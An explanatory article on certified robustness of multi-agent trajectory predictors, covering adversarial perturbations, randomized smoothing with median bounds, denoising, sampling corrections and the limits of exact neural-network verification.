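# Certified Robustness of Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction for Collision Avoidance

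## What does a trajectory predictor do, and what can go wrong with its input?

Trajectory prediction estimates where the people and vehicles in a scene will go over the next few seconds from their recent positions. The planning software in self-driving cars and mobile robots uses these predictions to decide when to brake or steer to avoid a collision. Most current predictors are neural networks that learn from recorded movement. Their average accuracy is good, but a small error in the observed positions can shift their output by a metre or more. Work on certified robustness tries to surround a prediction with a region and prove that no input error up to a stated size can move the prediction outside it.

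### One scene, step by step

A woman is walking along a pavement while a man comes towards her, and sensors on a nearby robot record their positions every 0.4 seconds. A predictor for pedestrians usually receives the last nine positions of every agent and returns the next twelve. *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi, 2020) adopted this setup for its benchmark, TrajNet++. An agent is any pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle or robot whose movement matters in the scene. Each position is a pair of coordinates in metres, so the woman's observed track is 18 numbers and her predicted path is 24. The prediction covers the next 4.8 seconds, during which she walks about six metres.

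The man's track belongs in the input because he affects what the woman does. If he were ahead of her and walking the same way, she would match his pace, but if he were walking towards her from the same spot, she would slow down or step aside. To capture this, Kothari and colleagues laid a 16 by 16 grid around the pedestrian and entered each neighbour's relative velocity in the cell where that neighbour stood, so the input stays the same size however many people are nearby. On real scenes with many interactions, a network given no information about neighbours predicted that the pedestrian would hit somebody in 13.6% of cases. Adding the grid reduced this to 5.4% but barely brought the predictions closer to the true path. However, once the man's track influences the woman's prediction, an error in his track can change her prediction too.

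Predictors also differ in how they handle several agents. A separate predictor reads every agent's track but forecasts only one agent, so the user runs it again for each of the others. A joint predictor forecasts the whole scene at once. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) covers only separate predictors. The difference matters when the woman and the man have to pass each other. Suppose each is equally likely to keep to their own left or their own right, and they pass safely only if both choose left or both choose right. Separate forecasts can get each person's probabilities right but don't show which choices occur together. Combining them as if they were independent would predict a collision half the time. A joint forecast can put all its probability on the two combinations in which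 they pass. The network of Kothari and colleagues is in between. It predicts one step for each pedestrian, then uses all the predicted positions as input for predicting the next step.

The same encounter shows why many predictors return several alternative futures, or modes, for one agent. She may pass the man on either side, and the nine observed positions may not show which. Training that minimises average distance can push a single prediction towards the middle, straight at him. A predictor with two modes can include both paths. The usual score counts only the mode nearest to the true path, so twenty evenly spread guesses can score well even if they don't depend on the input. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend scoring three modes instead of twenty.

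### Measuring the error

The two main measures of prediction error are average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE). ADE is the distance between the predicted and true positions, averaged over all predicted steps, and FDE is that distance at the last step. In a three-step version of the woman's path, the predicted positions run straight ahead through (0.5, 0), (1.0, 0) and (1.5, 0), in metres. She actually slows and steps aside, through (0.5, 0.1), (1.0, 0.3) and (1.2, 0.4). The three distances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 m, so ADE is 0.3 m and FDE is 0.5 m.

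The errors are larger over the full twelve steps. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad et al., 2024, revised June 2025), the first study to put certified bounds on this task, reports an FDE of 1.12 m for EqMotion, the most accurate of the four predictors tested. This is an average over scenes, assuming the observed tracks are correct.

The datasets behind such figures differ considerably in what they record and how far ahead a model must predict. The descriptions below follow Kothari and colleagues for pedestrians, Schumann and colleagues for L-GAP and rounD, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, for the other driving data.

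| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| ETH | About 750 pedestrians at two locations |
| UCY | About 780 pedestrians in three scenes |
| WildTrack | Crowds in front of ETH Zurich |
| L-CAS | More than 900 pedestrian tracks indoors |
| CFF | 42 million pedestrian tracks from train stations |
| TrajNet++ | Benchmark of scenes from the five sets above, mostly with interactions, plus simulated scenes |
| ApolloScape | City traffic; 6 observed and 6 predicted steps, two per second |
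| NGSIM | Highway traffic; 15 observed and 25 predicted steps, five per second |
| nuScenes | City traffic with maps; 4 observed and 12 predicted steps, two per second |
| L-GAP | Driving simulator; left turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle |
| rounD | Traffic at German roundabouts |

### Where bad input comes from

On a working robot, one program detects people in each sensor frame and another links the detections into tracks. The detector may misplace a person by ten centimetres or miss him for a moment. The tracker may confuse him with somebody else, an error called an identity switch. *SHARP* (2026) simulates such switches by deleting the links between an agent's successive appearances, and reports that its own predictor still works well. Bahari and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf detector and tracker on nuScenes and compared the predictions from its tracks with those from the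 correct ones. In the example scenes they show, the imperfect track makes the prediction far less accurate, but these examples don't establish how often that happens.

The other source of bad input is deliberate attack. An attacker looks for the small change that does the most damage, which ordinary sensor noise would rarely produce. For instance, an attacker might drive a car along a slightly unusual path so that a nearby self-driving car forecasts a lane change that never happens.

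A single mathematical description covers both sources. The woman's nine observed positions form a list of 18 numbers, X, which is a point in 18-dimensional space. A perturbation r is any change to the list, so the predictor receives X + r. The size of r is its Euclidean norm, ‖r‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the 18 squared changes. The inputs with ‖r‖₂ ≤ R fill a ball of radius R around X, and R is the certification radius if a guarantee holds throughout the ball.

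Bahari and colleagues set R to 0.1 metres. This limits the size of the perturbation to the whole track, so an error of 10 cm in one position reaches the limit, and equal errors in all nine positions can be at most 3.3 cm each. The definition does not depend on how likely a perturbation is, so a guarantee over the ball holds for both noise and attacks. It does not hold for large errors. If a tracker confuses the man with someone a metre away, even for one frame, the perturbation is ten times the radius.

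Even this small ball contains harmful inputs. Bahari and colleagues searched it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the error and then pulls the input back inside the ball. On a subset of TrajNet++, this raised EqMotion's FDE from 1.12 to 1.73 m. A stronger search might raise it further, so 1.73 m is only a lower bound on the worst-case FDE within the ball.

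### The first attacks and the first defences

Attacks on driving predictors came before any attempt at certification. Zhang and colleagues studied a "white-box" attack, in which the attacker drives a car near the victim and knows the parameters of the victim's prediction model. They let each observed position move by at most 1 m, roughly how far a car in the centre of its lane can shift without leaving it, and kept speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within the range found in the data. Across three models and three datasets, the attack raised ADE by an average of 167% and FDE by 150%. With a limit of 0.2 m per position, tested on ApolloScape, it still raised them by 86% and 80%. Moving each of six positions by 0.2 m gives a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 0.49 m, nearly five times the radius that Bahari and colleagues later certified.

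Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a wrong forecast creates a hazard. A car drives alongside the self-driving car, and perturbations of up to 0.5 m shift the other car's predicted path 1.27 m to the left, compared with an error of 0.18 m without them. The predicted path now crosses the self-driving car's lane, so the planning rules require braking at 12 m/s², which is harder than normal driving allows. They also found that the most accurate model on clean data was not always the most accurate under attack.

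In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) doubted that a real car could drive such tracks. Datasets such as nuScenes give positions only twice a second, so accelerations computed from them are unreliable. The nuScenes maximum comes out above 20 m/s², while a top sports car manages about 10 m/s². The AdvDO attack first reconstructs a dense, drivable track and then alters the car's acceleration and steering curvature instead of its positions. They tested it on AgentFormer, a predictor that lets one agent's state at one moment affect another agent's state at a later one. With map input, AgentFormer's ADE was 1.83 m on clean data. The search of Zhang and colleagues raised this to 2.34 m, but 10% of its tracks broke the curvature limits. With realistic limits, the same search reached only 1.88 m, while the AdvDO attack reached 3.39 m. Some of the damage from the earlier search therefore depended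 on motions that no car could make, but the AdvDO attack did more damage within realistic limits.

The attacker's track also changed the forecasts for other vehicles, though less than the forecast for the attacker's own car. When planners used these forecasts in simulation, the errors led to collisions in 7 to 26 of 150 scenes. Cao and colleagues suggest that AgentFormer may be easier to attack because it directly links agents across time, which helps accuracy on clean data.

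The early defences were heuristic. They weakened known attacks but gave no guarantee against unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues added random perturbations to the training data and ran a smoothing filter over the observed tracks. (This filter evens out a single track and is unrelated to a smoothed predictor, which runs a model on many noisy copies of the input and combines the results.) Together, the two measures cut the error under attack by 26% but raised the error on normal tracks by 11%. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples, gave a better trade-off. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) combined it with data augmentation, which improved performance on attacked data by 46% and reduced it by 3% on clean data.

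Such percentages hold for the attacks tested, but may not hold for others. In the AdvDO experiments, a model trained on the older, less realistic attack did much worse than one trained on the new attack. Citing earlier work on adversarial examples, Bahari and colleagues argue more generally that heuristic defences eventually fail against a strong enough adversary, which is their main argument for certification.

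Attack studies usually judge a prediction against the future recorded in the dataset. But an attacker who had driven the altered approach might not have been able to follow that recorded future, so a prediction that differs from it might not be wrong. In *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025), Schumann and colleagues therefore constrain the future part of the track as well as the past, so that the whole track remains plausible driving. They report that most leading models still degrade significantly under these stricter attacks.

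Surveys suggest that defence has received less attention than attack. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) found 17 papers that directly address the evaluation or improvement of robustness, most of which perturb the data and report ADE and FDE. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) listed several kinds of adversarial training and a defence that uses causal inference. It also criticised much research for still assuming white-box access, although most driving systems keep their models hidden. *DTP-Attack* (2026) is one attack that doesn't need such access. In March 2026 Schumann and colleagues still called research on countermeasures "very limited". Bahari and colleagues had applied randomized smoothing, the technique behind smoothed predictors, to trajectories two years earlier, but Schumann and colleagues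 believed that nobody had yet done so. This suggests that the work on pedestrians and the work on cars overlap little.

### Three questions behind one word

A guarantee of "robustness" may concern any of three things, and it is easy to take one for another.

A robustness test measures how much the prediction changes when the input changes, by comparing the prediction from the correct track with those from perturbed tracks. The test doesn't use the woman's actual path, so a model that returned the same path for every input would pass perfectly despite being useless. A certified bound is a region, usually a box at each time step, that the prediction cannot leave under any perturbation within R.

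Whether the prediction stays near the true path depends on the model's accuracy as well as its stability, and checking this requires a recording of the true path. If a forecast ends 0.5 m from the true endpoint and no allowed perturbation can move its end by more than 0.2 m, the endpoint error cannot exceed 0.7 m under any allowed perturbation.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to size a region so that it contains the true position with a chosen probability, say 90%. Bahari and colleagues distinguish this from their own method, which bounds the model's output rather than the true position. The conformal guarantee also depends on the data used to set the region's size.

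The answers can differ within a single scene. In the three-step example, the predictor predicted that the woman would be at (1.5, 0), and she ended up at (1.2, 0.4). A certified box extending 0.2 m to each side of the predicted point would not have contained her, but the certificate would still have been correct.

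## How does randomized smoothing put a certified bound around a prediction?

Randomized smoothing runs a predictor many times on noisy copies of the same track. The middle of the resulting predictions becomes the new prediction, and their spread gives a limit on how far a small input error could move it. The method uses only the predictor's outputs, so it works with a neural network of any size or design. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the underlying result for image classifiers. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) extended it to models that output numbers, in this case the corner coordinates of boxes around objects in an image. Bahari and colleagues then applied both versions to pedestrian paths.

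### From a track to twelve boxes

The procedure makes n copies of the woman's observed track X and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the 18 numbers in every copy. Bahari and colleagues used n = 100 and values of σ from 0.08 to 0.4 m. At σ = 0.2 m the copies no longer resemble someone walking, because she covers about half a metre between observations and the noise changes each of those displacements with a standard deviation of 0.28 m in each direction. A second model, the denoiser, therefore cleans every copy before the base predictor turns it into a path. This produces 100 predicted paths of 24 numbers each.

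The procedure then treats the 24 numbers separately. For example, it sorts the 100 predicted values of the woman's sideways position at step 12 and takes their median as the smoothed prediction. The edges of the certified bound are two other percentiles of these values, the 30.9th and the 69.1st when R = 0.1 and σ = 0.2. Suppose the median is 0.1 m and the two percentiles are −0.2 m and 0.3 m. Under the certificate, no change to her track with a norm of up to 0.1 m can then move the smoothed prediction of that coordinate below −0.2 m or above 0.3 m. The bounds on the two coordinates form a rectangle at each step, so the twelve predicted steps give twelve rectangles.

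This statement applies only to the smoothed predictor. A single run of the base predictor on a perturbed track may still give a prediction outside the box. A robot has only the measured track, but if the correct track lies within R of it, the box around the measured track's prediction also contains the prediction that the correct track would have given. The basic version adds noise only to the woman's track, so the certificate assumes that the man's track is correct.

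### Why two percentiles bound the median

A track is "low" if the predictor, given that track, puts the woman at or below a chosen threshold, say 0.3 m, at step 12. The low tracks form a region in 18-dimensional space, perhaps a very irregular one. The noisy copies of X form a round cloud centred on X, and a share p of that cloud lies inside the region. A perturbation r moves the centre of the cloud to X + r but does not move the region. The bound depends on how much of the cloud this shift can move out of the region.

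Cohen and colleagues found the worst case. Among all regions that hold a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses most is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, with the boundary perpendicular to r. For a half-space only the distance along r matters, so the problem has a single dimension. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. The boundary stands Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the move brings the centre ‖r‖₂/σ standard deviations closer to it. The share still inside is

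Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖r‖₂/σ).

Any other region with the same p keeps at least this much.

The median stays at or below 0.3 m as long as at least half of the cloud remains in the low region. Since Φ(0) = ½, this holds for every perturbation within R if Φ⁻¹(p) ≥ R/σ, or equivalently if p ≥ Φ(R/σ). The smallest threshold that meets the condition is the value below which a share Φ(R/σ) of the noisy predictions fall, and that value is the upper edge of the box. The mirror-image argument gives the lower edge. If q_p(X) denotes the value below which a share p of the noisy predictions fall and f̃ denotes the smoothed predictor, the median bound is

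q_Φ(−R/σ)(X) ≤ f̃(X + r) ≤ q_Φ(R/σ)(X)  for every r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ R.

With R = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, R/σ is 0.5 and Φ(0.5) is 0.691. If 69.1% of the noisy predictions lie at or below 0.3 m, at least 50% will still do so after any allowed perturbation.

Cohen and colleagues used the same inequality to find a radius. If a share p > 1/2 of the noisy copies of a photograph get the label "cat", then "cat" keeps its majority for every perturbation smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone. Chiang and colleagues instead fixed the radius and solved for the percentile. The argument holds for any base model.

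The noise is much larger than the errors it protects against. A noise draw of 18 numbers with σ = 0.2 has a typical norm of 0.85 m, more than eight times R, so a perturbation within R shifts the distribution of noisy inputs by only a small fraction of its width.

### Why the mean gives a looser bound

Bahari and colleagues also tried averaging the noisy predictions instead of taking their median. One extreme prediction, however rare, can shift an average by any amount, so a bound on the mean requires limits on the predictor's output, while a bound on the median does not. Predicted positions have no natural limits, so Bahari and colleagues ran each predictor on the whole training set and recorded the lowest value l and the highest value u of each output coordinate. They then forced every later prediction into that range, a step they call adaptive clamping. If someone runs faster than anybody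 in the training data, clamping may cut the predicted path short.

For a mean-smoothed predictor the bound is

l + (u − l)·Φ((η − R)/σ) ≤ f̃(X + r) ≤ l + (u − l)·Φ((η + R)/σ), where η = σ·Φ⁻¹((f̃(X) − l)/(u − l)).

Suppose clamping confines a coordinate to [−10, 10] m and the noisy predictions average 2 m, again with R = 0.1 and σ = 0.2. The average lies 60% of the way up the range, and Φ⁻¹(0.6) is 0.253. Subtracting and adding R/σ = 0.5 gives −0.247 and 0.753. Applying Φ to these values gives 40.3% and 77.4% of the range, so the bound runs from about −1.9 to 5.5 m.

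The mean bound does not depend on how widely the individual predictions scatter. An average of 2 m could come from 100 predictions between 1.9 and 2.1 m, or from 60 predictions at 10 m and the other 40 at −10 m. The bound must also hold in the second case, where a perturbation could change the 60:40 split to about 40:60 or 77:23. The median bound does depend on the scatter. If the predictions follow a normal distribution around 2 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the median bound runs from 1.95 to 2.05 m, while the mean bound is still 7.4 m wide.

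Chiang and colleagues also point out that the width of the mean bound depends on where the average falls within the range. If the average in this example were 9 m instead of 2 m, the bound would run from 7.5 to 9.7 m. It would be narrower only because the average is close to the upper limit, even if the predictor is no more stable there.

Bahari and colleagues found that median smoothing gave considerably smaller boxes than mean smoothing, and they used the median from then on. They suggest that outliers among the noisy predictions shift the mean. This may partly explain the difference, but the mean-smoothing formula gives a wide bound even without outliers. The looseness comes from the proof, so a mean-smoothed predictor may in practice be just as stable as a median-smoothed one.

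Medians can also cause problems when the noisy predictions fall into two groups. Suppose 75% of the runs predict that the woman will pass to the left of the man and 25% to the right. The percentiles from 30.9 to 69.1 are then all in the left-hand group, so the box stays on that side. With a 60/40 split, the box stretches across both groups and covers the man between them. Smoothing also takes the median of each coordinate separately, so the smoothed path can combine a forward position from one run with a sideways position from another, and may not match any single run.

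### A predictor simple enough to check by hand

A constant-velocity predictor extrapolates the woman's motion between the last two observations. If x₀ is her latest position along one axis and x₋₁ the one before, her predicted position at step 12 is x₀ + 12(x₀ − x₋₁), or 13x₀ − 12x₋₁. This predictor is linear because each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights w.

For a linear predictor with weights w, the median bound can be calculated exactly. Gaussian noise on the input gives Gaussian noise on the output, with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The upper edge of the box lies R/σ of these standard deviations above the median, which is R/σ × σ‖w‖₂ = R‖w‖₂. The σ cancels, so the half-width is the same for any amount of smoothing. It also equals the worst-case change in the output, because the most damaging perturbation of norm R points along w and moves the output by R‖w‖₂.

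The weights 13 and −12 have a norm of 17.7, so the half-width at R = 0.1 is 1.77 m for each coordinate. The perturbation that shifts the prediction by 1.77 m moves the last position by 7.3 cm and the previous one by 6.8 cm in the opposite direction. This changes the estimated velocity, and the predictor carries that error forward for twelve steps. At the first predicted step, the half-width is only 0.22 m. Bahari and colleagues also found larger boxes at later steps for EqMotion.

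Averaging the velocity over all nine observed positions makes the prediction 2.5x₀ − 1.5x₋₈. The norm of the weights falls to 2.92 and the half-width to 0.29 m. Fitting a straight line to all nine positions by least squares reduces the half-width to 0.21 m, the minimum for any linear predictor that extends straight, steady walking correctly. However, using all nine positions makes the prediction slower to react to a turn. If the woman turned a second ago, her average velocity still points mostly in her old direction.

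Sideways and forward errors draw on the same limited perturbation. Whatever part of the 0.1 m goes into moving the forward coordinate is not available for the sideways one. For a constant-velocity predictor the positions that the prediction can actually reach form a disc of radius 1.77 m, which touches the four sides of the box but leaves out its corners. A corner is 2.50 m from the centre, and reaching it would take a perturbation of norm 0.14 m. The disc fills 79% of the square. (A predictor whose two coordinates both depended on the same combination of inputs could reach two opposite corners, but that would be a strange way to predict walking.)

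Bahari and colleagues measure box size by exactly this distance to a corner. Their final bound half-diameter (FBD) is half the diagonal of the box at the last predicted step:

FBD = ½ √((width)² + (height)²).

The two-position predictor has an FBD of 2.50 m, and the nine-position average has an FBD of 0.41 m. The paper describes FBD as the distance from the prediction to the farthest point of the box, but this is only true when the prediction is at the center of the box. If the box extends 0.2 m to one side of the median prediction and 0.6 m to the other in both coordinates, FBD is 0.57 m, while the farthest corner is 0.85 m away.

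A small FBD does not by itself show that a model is good. The nine-position average is a simple model of how people walk, yet it has less than half the FBD of smoothed EqMotion (0.99 m at an FDE of 1.13 m).

Neural networks are not linear, so σ does affect the size of the box. When σ rises from 0.08 to 0.4 m at R = 0.1, the edges of the box move inwards from the 10.6th and 89.4th percentiles to the 40.1th and 59.9th, while the noisy predictions spread out. In a linear predictor the two effects cancel, but Bahari and colleagues found that boxes shrank as σ grew, so the spread of the predictions must have grown less than in proportion to the noise. A large enough σ makes the smoothed predictor useless. The 2024 version of the paper points out that an infinite σ would make it return the same values for every track, with the tightest possible bound.

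### Cleaning the noisy copies

Most predictors learn from clean tracks and do badly on noisy ones. Cohen and colleagues dealt with the same problem in image classifiers by training them on noisy images. Chiang and colleagues left the object detector unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. Without the denoiser, their best smoothed detector's average precision, a standard score for detection, fell from 32.0% to 9.5%, and the average precision they could certify fell from 4.2% to 0.4%.

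The certificate remains valid when a denoiser is added, because the proof applies to any function of the input and so covers the denoiser and predictor as a single base predictor. A poor denoiser may still reduce accuracy or enlarge the box. In the linear example, averaging over nine positions acts as a denoiser because it makes the prediction depend less on any single observation.

The denoiser in the 2025 version is a small diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images. It has four convolutional layers and two linear ones. During training, Gaussian noise is added to a real track in steps, and the network learns to predict the total noise added. At run time, as Bahari and colleagues explain in their supplement, the system uses σ to work out how many steps of noise the track has received, then removes the noise step by step. The denoiser is trained only on tracks, independently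 of the predictor, so the same one can serve several predictors.

Bahari and colleagues compared the diffusion denoiser with three standard filters by measuring how much noise each left in the track. When the input noise was 0.24 m, polynomial fitting left 0.22 m, a moving average 0.18 m, a Wiener filter (a classical statistical method) 0.16 m and the denoiser 0.14 m. When the input noise was 0.08 m, the Wiener filter and the denoiser both left 0.06 m.

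The effect on the boxes was large. The comparison below is for EqMotion with σ adjusted so that both variants have the same FDE.

| FDE (m) | FBD without denoiser (m) | FBD with denoiser (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

However, the 2024 version, in which Bahari and colleagues used the Wiener filter, reports the same six figures. The figures probably come from that earlier experiment, though the two denoisers may have happened to give equal boxes to the nearest centimetre at all three settings. Either way, the table supports the claim that denoising shrinks the boxes by about a third, but it does not show that the diffusion model does so better than a much simpler filter.

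In a separate experiment, Bahari and colleagues tested the diffusion denoiser on robot navigation, without any certificate. They trained a simulated robot to cross a crowd by imitating 5,000 episodes of an existing navigation program. The robot collided in 13.1% of runs with clean input and 21.0% with input noise of size 0.2. Adding the denoiser reduced the collision rate under the same noise to 15.1%. The comparison did not include a Wiener filter.

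### Certifying twenty futures at once

A predictor with k modes returns k paths for the same person, and the 2025 version of the procedure bounds all of them. It treats the predictor as one function with k × 24 outputs, sorts the noisy values of each output separately, and draws a box for every mode at every step. Bahari and colleagues tested this on a version of EqMotion with 20 modes.

This relies on each mode representing the same behaviour in every noisy run. If the third mode passes the man on the left in one run and on the right in another, the percentiles mix the two and the box for that mode covers both. The certificate would still be correct but not very informative. Chiang and colleagues had the same problem with object detectors, which list objects in no fixed order. Sorting the detections by location and grouping them by location and type raised certified average precision from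 1.24% to 4.18%. Instead of sorting, Bahari and colleagues assume that each mode captures a specific behaviour.

With 20 modes, the FBD was 0.64 m, compared with 0.99 m for the single-mode model, and FDE fell from 1.13 to 0.39 m. The paper attributes the smaller boxes to the narrower range of behaviour within each mode. But the 20-mode scores use only one mode per scene, chosen afterwards as the one whose box has its farthest point closest to the true final position. This rule favours small boxes, so some of the fall from 0.99 to 0.64 m may come from the selection. A robot can't make this choice, because it doesn't know the true path yet. It has 20 boxes at every step, and a careful planner would have to avoid all of them, or at least the likely ones.

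The 2024 version, which reported an FBD of 0.51 m, instead kept only the predicted path closest to the true one for each noisy copy, then took percentiles of those paths. Because this smoothing requires the true path, nobody could run it on a live scene. In *TrajRS*, a later paper on smoothing for pedestrian prediction, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe the approach of Bahari and colleagues as certifying only the single best mode. That description fits the 2024 version but not the revised one, which certifies every mode and picks one for scoring.

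### What smoothing costs

At the smallest noise level, σ = 0.08 m, smoothing raised FDE by 1% to 6%, depending on the predictor. In the paper's main comparison, EqMotion went from 1.12 to 1.14 m and AutoBot, another neural network, from 1.14 to 1.17 m. These increases are modest, but the certified boxes are large. An FBD of 0.99 m corresponds to a square 1.4 m on each side, at least as wide as many pavements.

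Accepting more error makes the box smaller, with diminishing returns. When the FDE of smoothed EqMotion rises from 1.13 to 1.2 m, FBD falls by 21 cm. Going from 1.3 to 1.4 m lowers FBD by only another 8 cm. At 1.4 m, the predictor's average final error is a quarter larger than before smoothing, and the box, if square, is still 0.8 m wide.

Social-Force, a model built from hand-written rules about how pedestrians attract and repel each other, had the largest boxes of the four predictors, which Bahari and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to input errors. EqMotion and AutoBot were about equal. The two versions of the paper contain conflicting results for D-Pool, a network that pools the relative positions and velocities of neighbours. In the 2025 version, D-Pool has smaller boxes than EqMotion and AutoBot at FDEs below 1.25 m. In the 2024 version, D-Pool has an FBD of 1.1 m at an FDE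 of 1.21 m, compared with 0.77 m for EqMotion.

Smoothing added little time. On one graphics card, EqMotion took 0.07 seconds to make a prediction, and its smoothed version with 100 samples took 0.1 seconds, because the card can process the noisy copies in parallel. This is fast enough, since new observations arrive every 0.4 seconds. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one large image, but they used 100,000 samples.

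### Can 100 samples guarantee anything?

Bahari and colleagues call their bounds guaranteed, but the theorem guarantees them only if the exact percentiles of the noisy predictions are known. Nobody can compute these exactly for a neural network, and 100 random draws give only an estimate. Cohen and colleagues call this the one major drawback of randomized smoothing. They widen the result until the chance of a false certificate is below a chosen level, which they set at 0.1%.

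For percentiles, the correction uses the binomial distribution. At σ = 0.2, the upper edge should be the true 69.1th percentile. Each noisy prediction has a 69.1% chance of falling below it, so the number out of 100 that do follows a binomial distribution with mean 69.1 and standard deviation 4.6. The 69th value in the sorted list is too low about half the time. In general, the kth value is too low when at least k predictions fall below the true percentile. The chance of this is 0.12% for the 83rd value and 0.05% for the 84th, so the corrected upper edge is the 84th value if we want to be 99.9% sure that it is at or beyond the true percentile. By symmetry, the lower edge is the 17th.

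The table gives the same calculation for three noise levels. The last column assumes that the noisy predictions follow a normal distribution.

| σ (m) | Exact upper percentile at R = 0.1 | Value to take out of 100 for 99.9% confidence | Typical increase in box width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 89.4 | 99th | 1.7 times |
| 0.20 | 69.1 | 84th | 1.9 times |
| 0.40 | 59.9 | 76th | 2.8 times |

The correction loosens the bounds most at high σ, where the reported boxes are smallest, so it would cancel some of the apparent gain from adding noise. These figures also apply to only one edge at a time. The woman's twelve boxes have 48 edges, and taking the 88th value for each upper edge and the 13th for each lower edge would give 99.9% confidence in all of them together at σ = 0.2.

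Neither version of the paper mentions such a correction. The algorithm in the 2025 supplement computes the edges directly from the formula for exact percentiles. The pseudo-code in the 2024 appendix does the same with PyTorch's ordinary quantile function, which at σ = 0.2 returns a value between the 69th and the 70th. On this evidence, the published FBD figures are only estimates of the certified box. Chiang and colleagues, whose median bound Bahari and colleagues adopted, did include the correction, drawing 2,000 samples per image and choosing the edges for 99.999% confidence. Zhang and colleagues also used binomial confidence limits for TrajRS, mostly with 10,000 samples.

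The omission weakens one of the paper's arguments. Bahari and colleagues criticise TrajPAC, which checks a predictor by fitting a linear model to its behaviour around a given track, for needing more than 30,000 samples and giving only a probabilistic result. A smoothed bound from sampled percentiles is also probabilistic, and without the correction, the probability that it holds is unstated. The correction would widen the box, and using more samples would reduce the widening but take more computation. At σ = 0.2, again assuming normal predictions, the corrected box would be about 27% wider than the exact one with 1,000 samples and 8% wider with 10,000.

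The smoothed prediction is also an estimate, so two runs on the same track with different noise give slightly different medians. With 100 normally distributed samples, the standard error of the median is about a quarter of the box's half-width at σ = 0.2. If a perturbation moves the exact median to the edge of the box, the sampled median will land outside about half the time, even when the box is correct.

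In practice the bound may be loose, because it allows for the worst function that could have produced the observed percentiles, and a real network is probably not that function. When Bahari and colleagues attacked the smoothed EqMotion with projected gradient descent, its predictions stayed inside the box in the scenes they show. The strongest attack that Chiang and colleagues tried on their smoothed detector reduced recall, the share of objects found, by only 1.1%, and they concluded that their bound was probably quite loose. But any looseness can't replace the correction, because the bound is tight for a linear predictor, and many pedestrians walk so steadily that a good predictor may behave almost linearly on their tracks.

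The bounds are guaranteed only for noise whose norm is at most R, although Bahari and colleagues claim in their conference slides that the method guarantees them "under any input noise distribution". Ordinary Gaussian sensor noise with a standard deviation of 3 cm per coordinate has a typical norm of about 13 cm over the woman's 18 coordinates. With R set to 10 cm, roughly nine out of ten such tracks would fall outside the certificate.

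## How can one certify that a prediction stays close to the true path?

A certified box limits how far an input error can move the prediction, but the woman may still walk outside it. A certificate of accuracy must show that no allowed error in the observed tracks puts the prediction more than a chosen distance s from the path she actually took. The most direct proof would analyse the network itself for every allowed input at once. Few researchers try this with trajectory predictors because the tools can't yet handle networks of that size and kind. Most researchers instead sample the predictor's outputs and accept a statistical guarantee.

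### Why exact verification is rare

Verification tools pass a whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer. At each layer they compute bounds that contain every possible value, but usually also some values the network cannot produce. For example, a ReLU, a common network unit, outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z can be anywhere between −1 and 1, a tool that uses linear bounds may bound the output from above by (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, but this bound allows values up to 0.5. The next layer starts from these loose bounds and loosens them further, so in a large network the final bounds can be too wide to be useful.

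A tool can remove the slack by treating positive and negative z as separate cases, but each unit split this way can double the number of cases. It can also cut the input region into smaller pieces, where straight lines fit better. Halving the range of each of the woman's 18 coordinates gives 262,144 pieces, and doing the same for the tracks of four people gives more than 10²¹. Good tools split only where it helps most, which delays this growth but does not prevent it.

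In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) put the practical limit for verifying neural controllers at a few hundred neurons. They call it intractable to directly verify learned motion planners, which can have millions. A controller runs again at every time step, so any looseness in the bounds at one step carries into the next. A predictor that feeds its output into the next step, like the network of Kothari and colleagues, would have the same difficulty.

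The limit is higher when a network runs only once. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 benchmarks, none of them for trajectory prediction. One uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its inclusion doesn't mean that the tools solved it, and some of its tests change only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind AgentFormer, are harder to verify. The transformer benchmark uses two image classifiers cut down to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, which recognised only about 60% of clean images.

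Nath and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the planner unverified. They verify a controller of at most 100 neurons that keeps the robot close to a plan fixed in advance. This works because the robot controls its own motion, so the method can't be used to keep a pedestrian near her predicted path.

Many pedestrian predictors sample their predicted paths at random, so the same input can produce different paths. A verifier then has to cover the possible random samples as well as the possible inputs.

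### TrajPAC: a linear stand-in for the error

*TRAJPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) treats the predictor as a black box. It samples the predictor's error around one recorded scene, fits a linear formula to the samples, and checks the formula instead of the predictor. The result is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning it holds, with a stated confidence, for all but a small share of cases.

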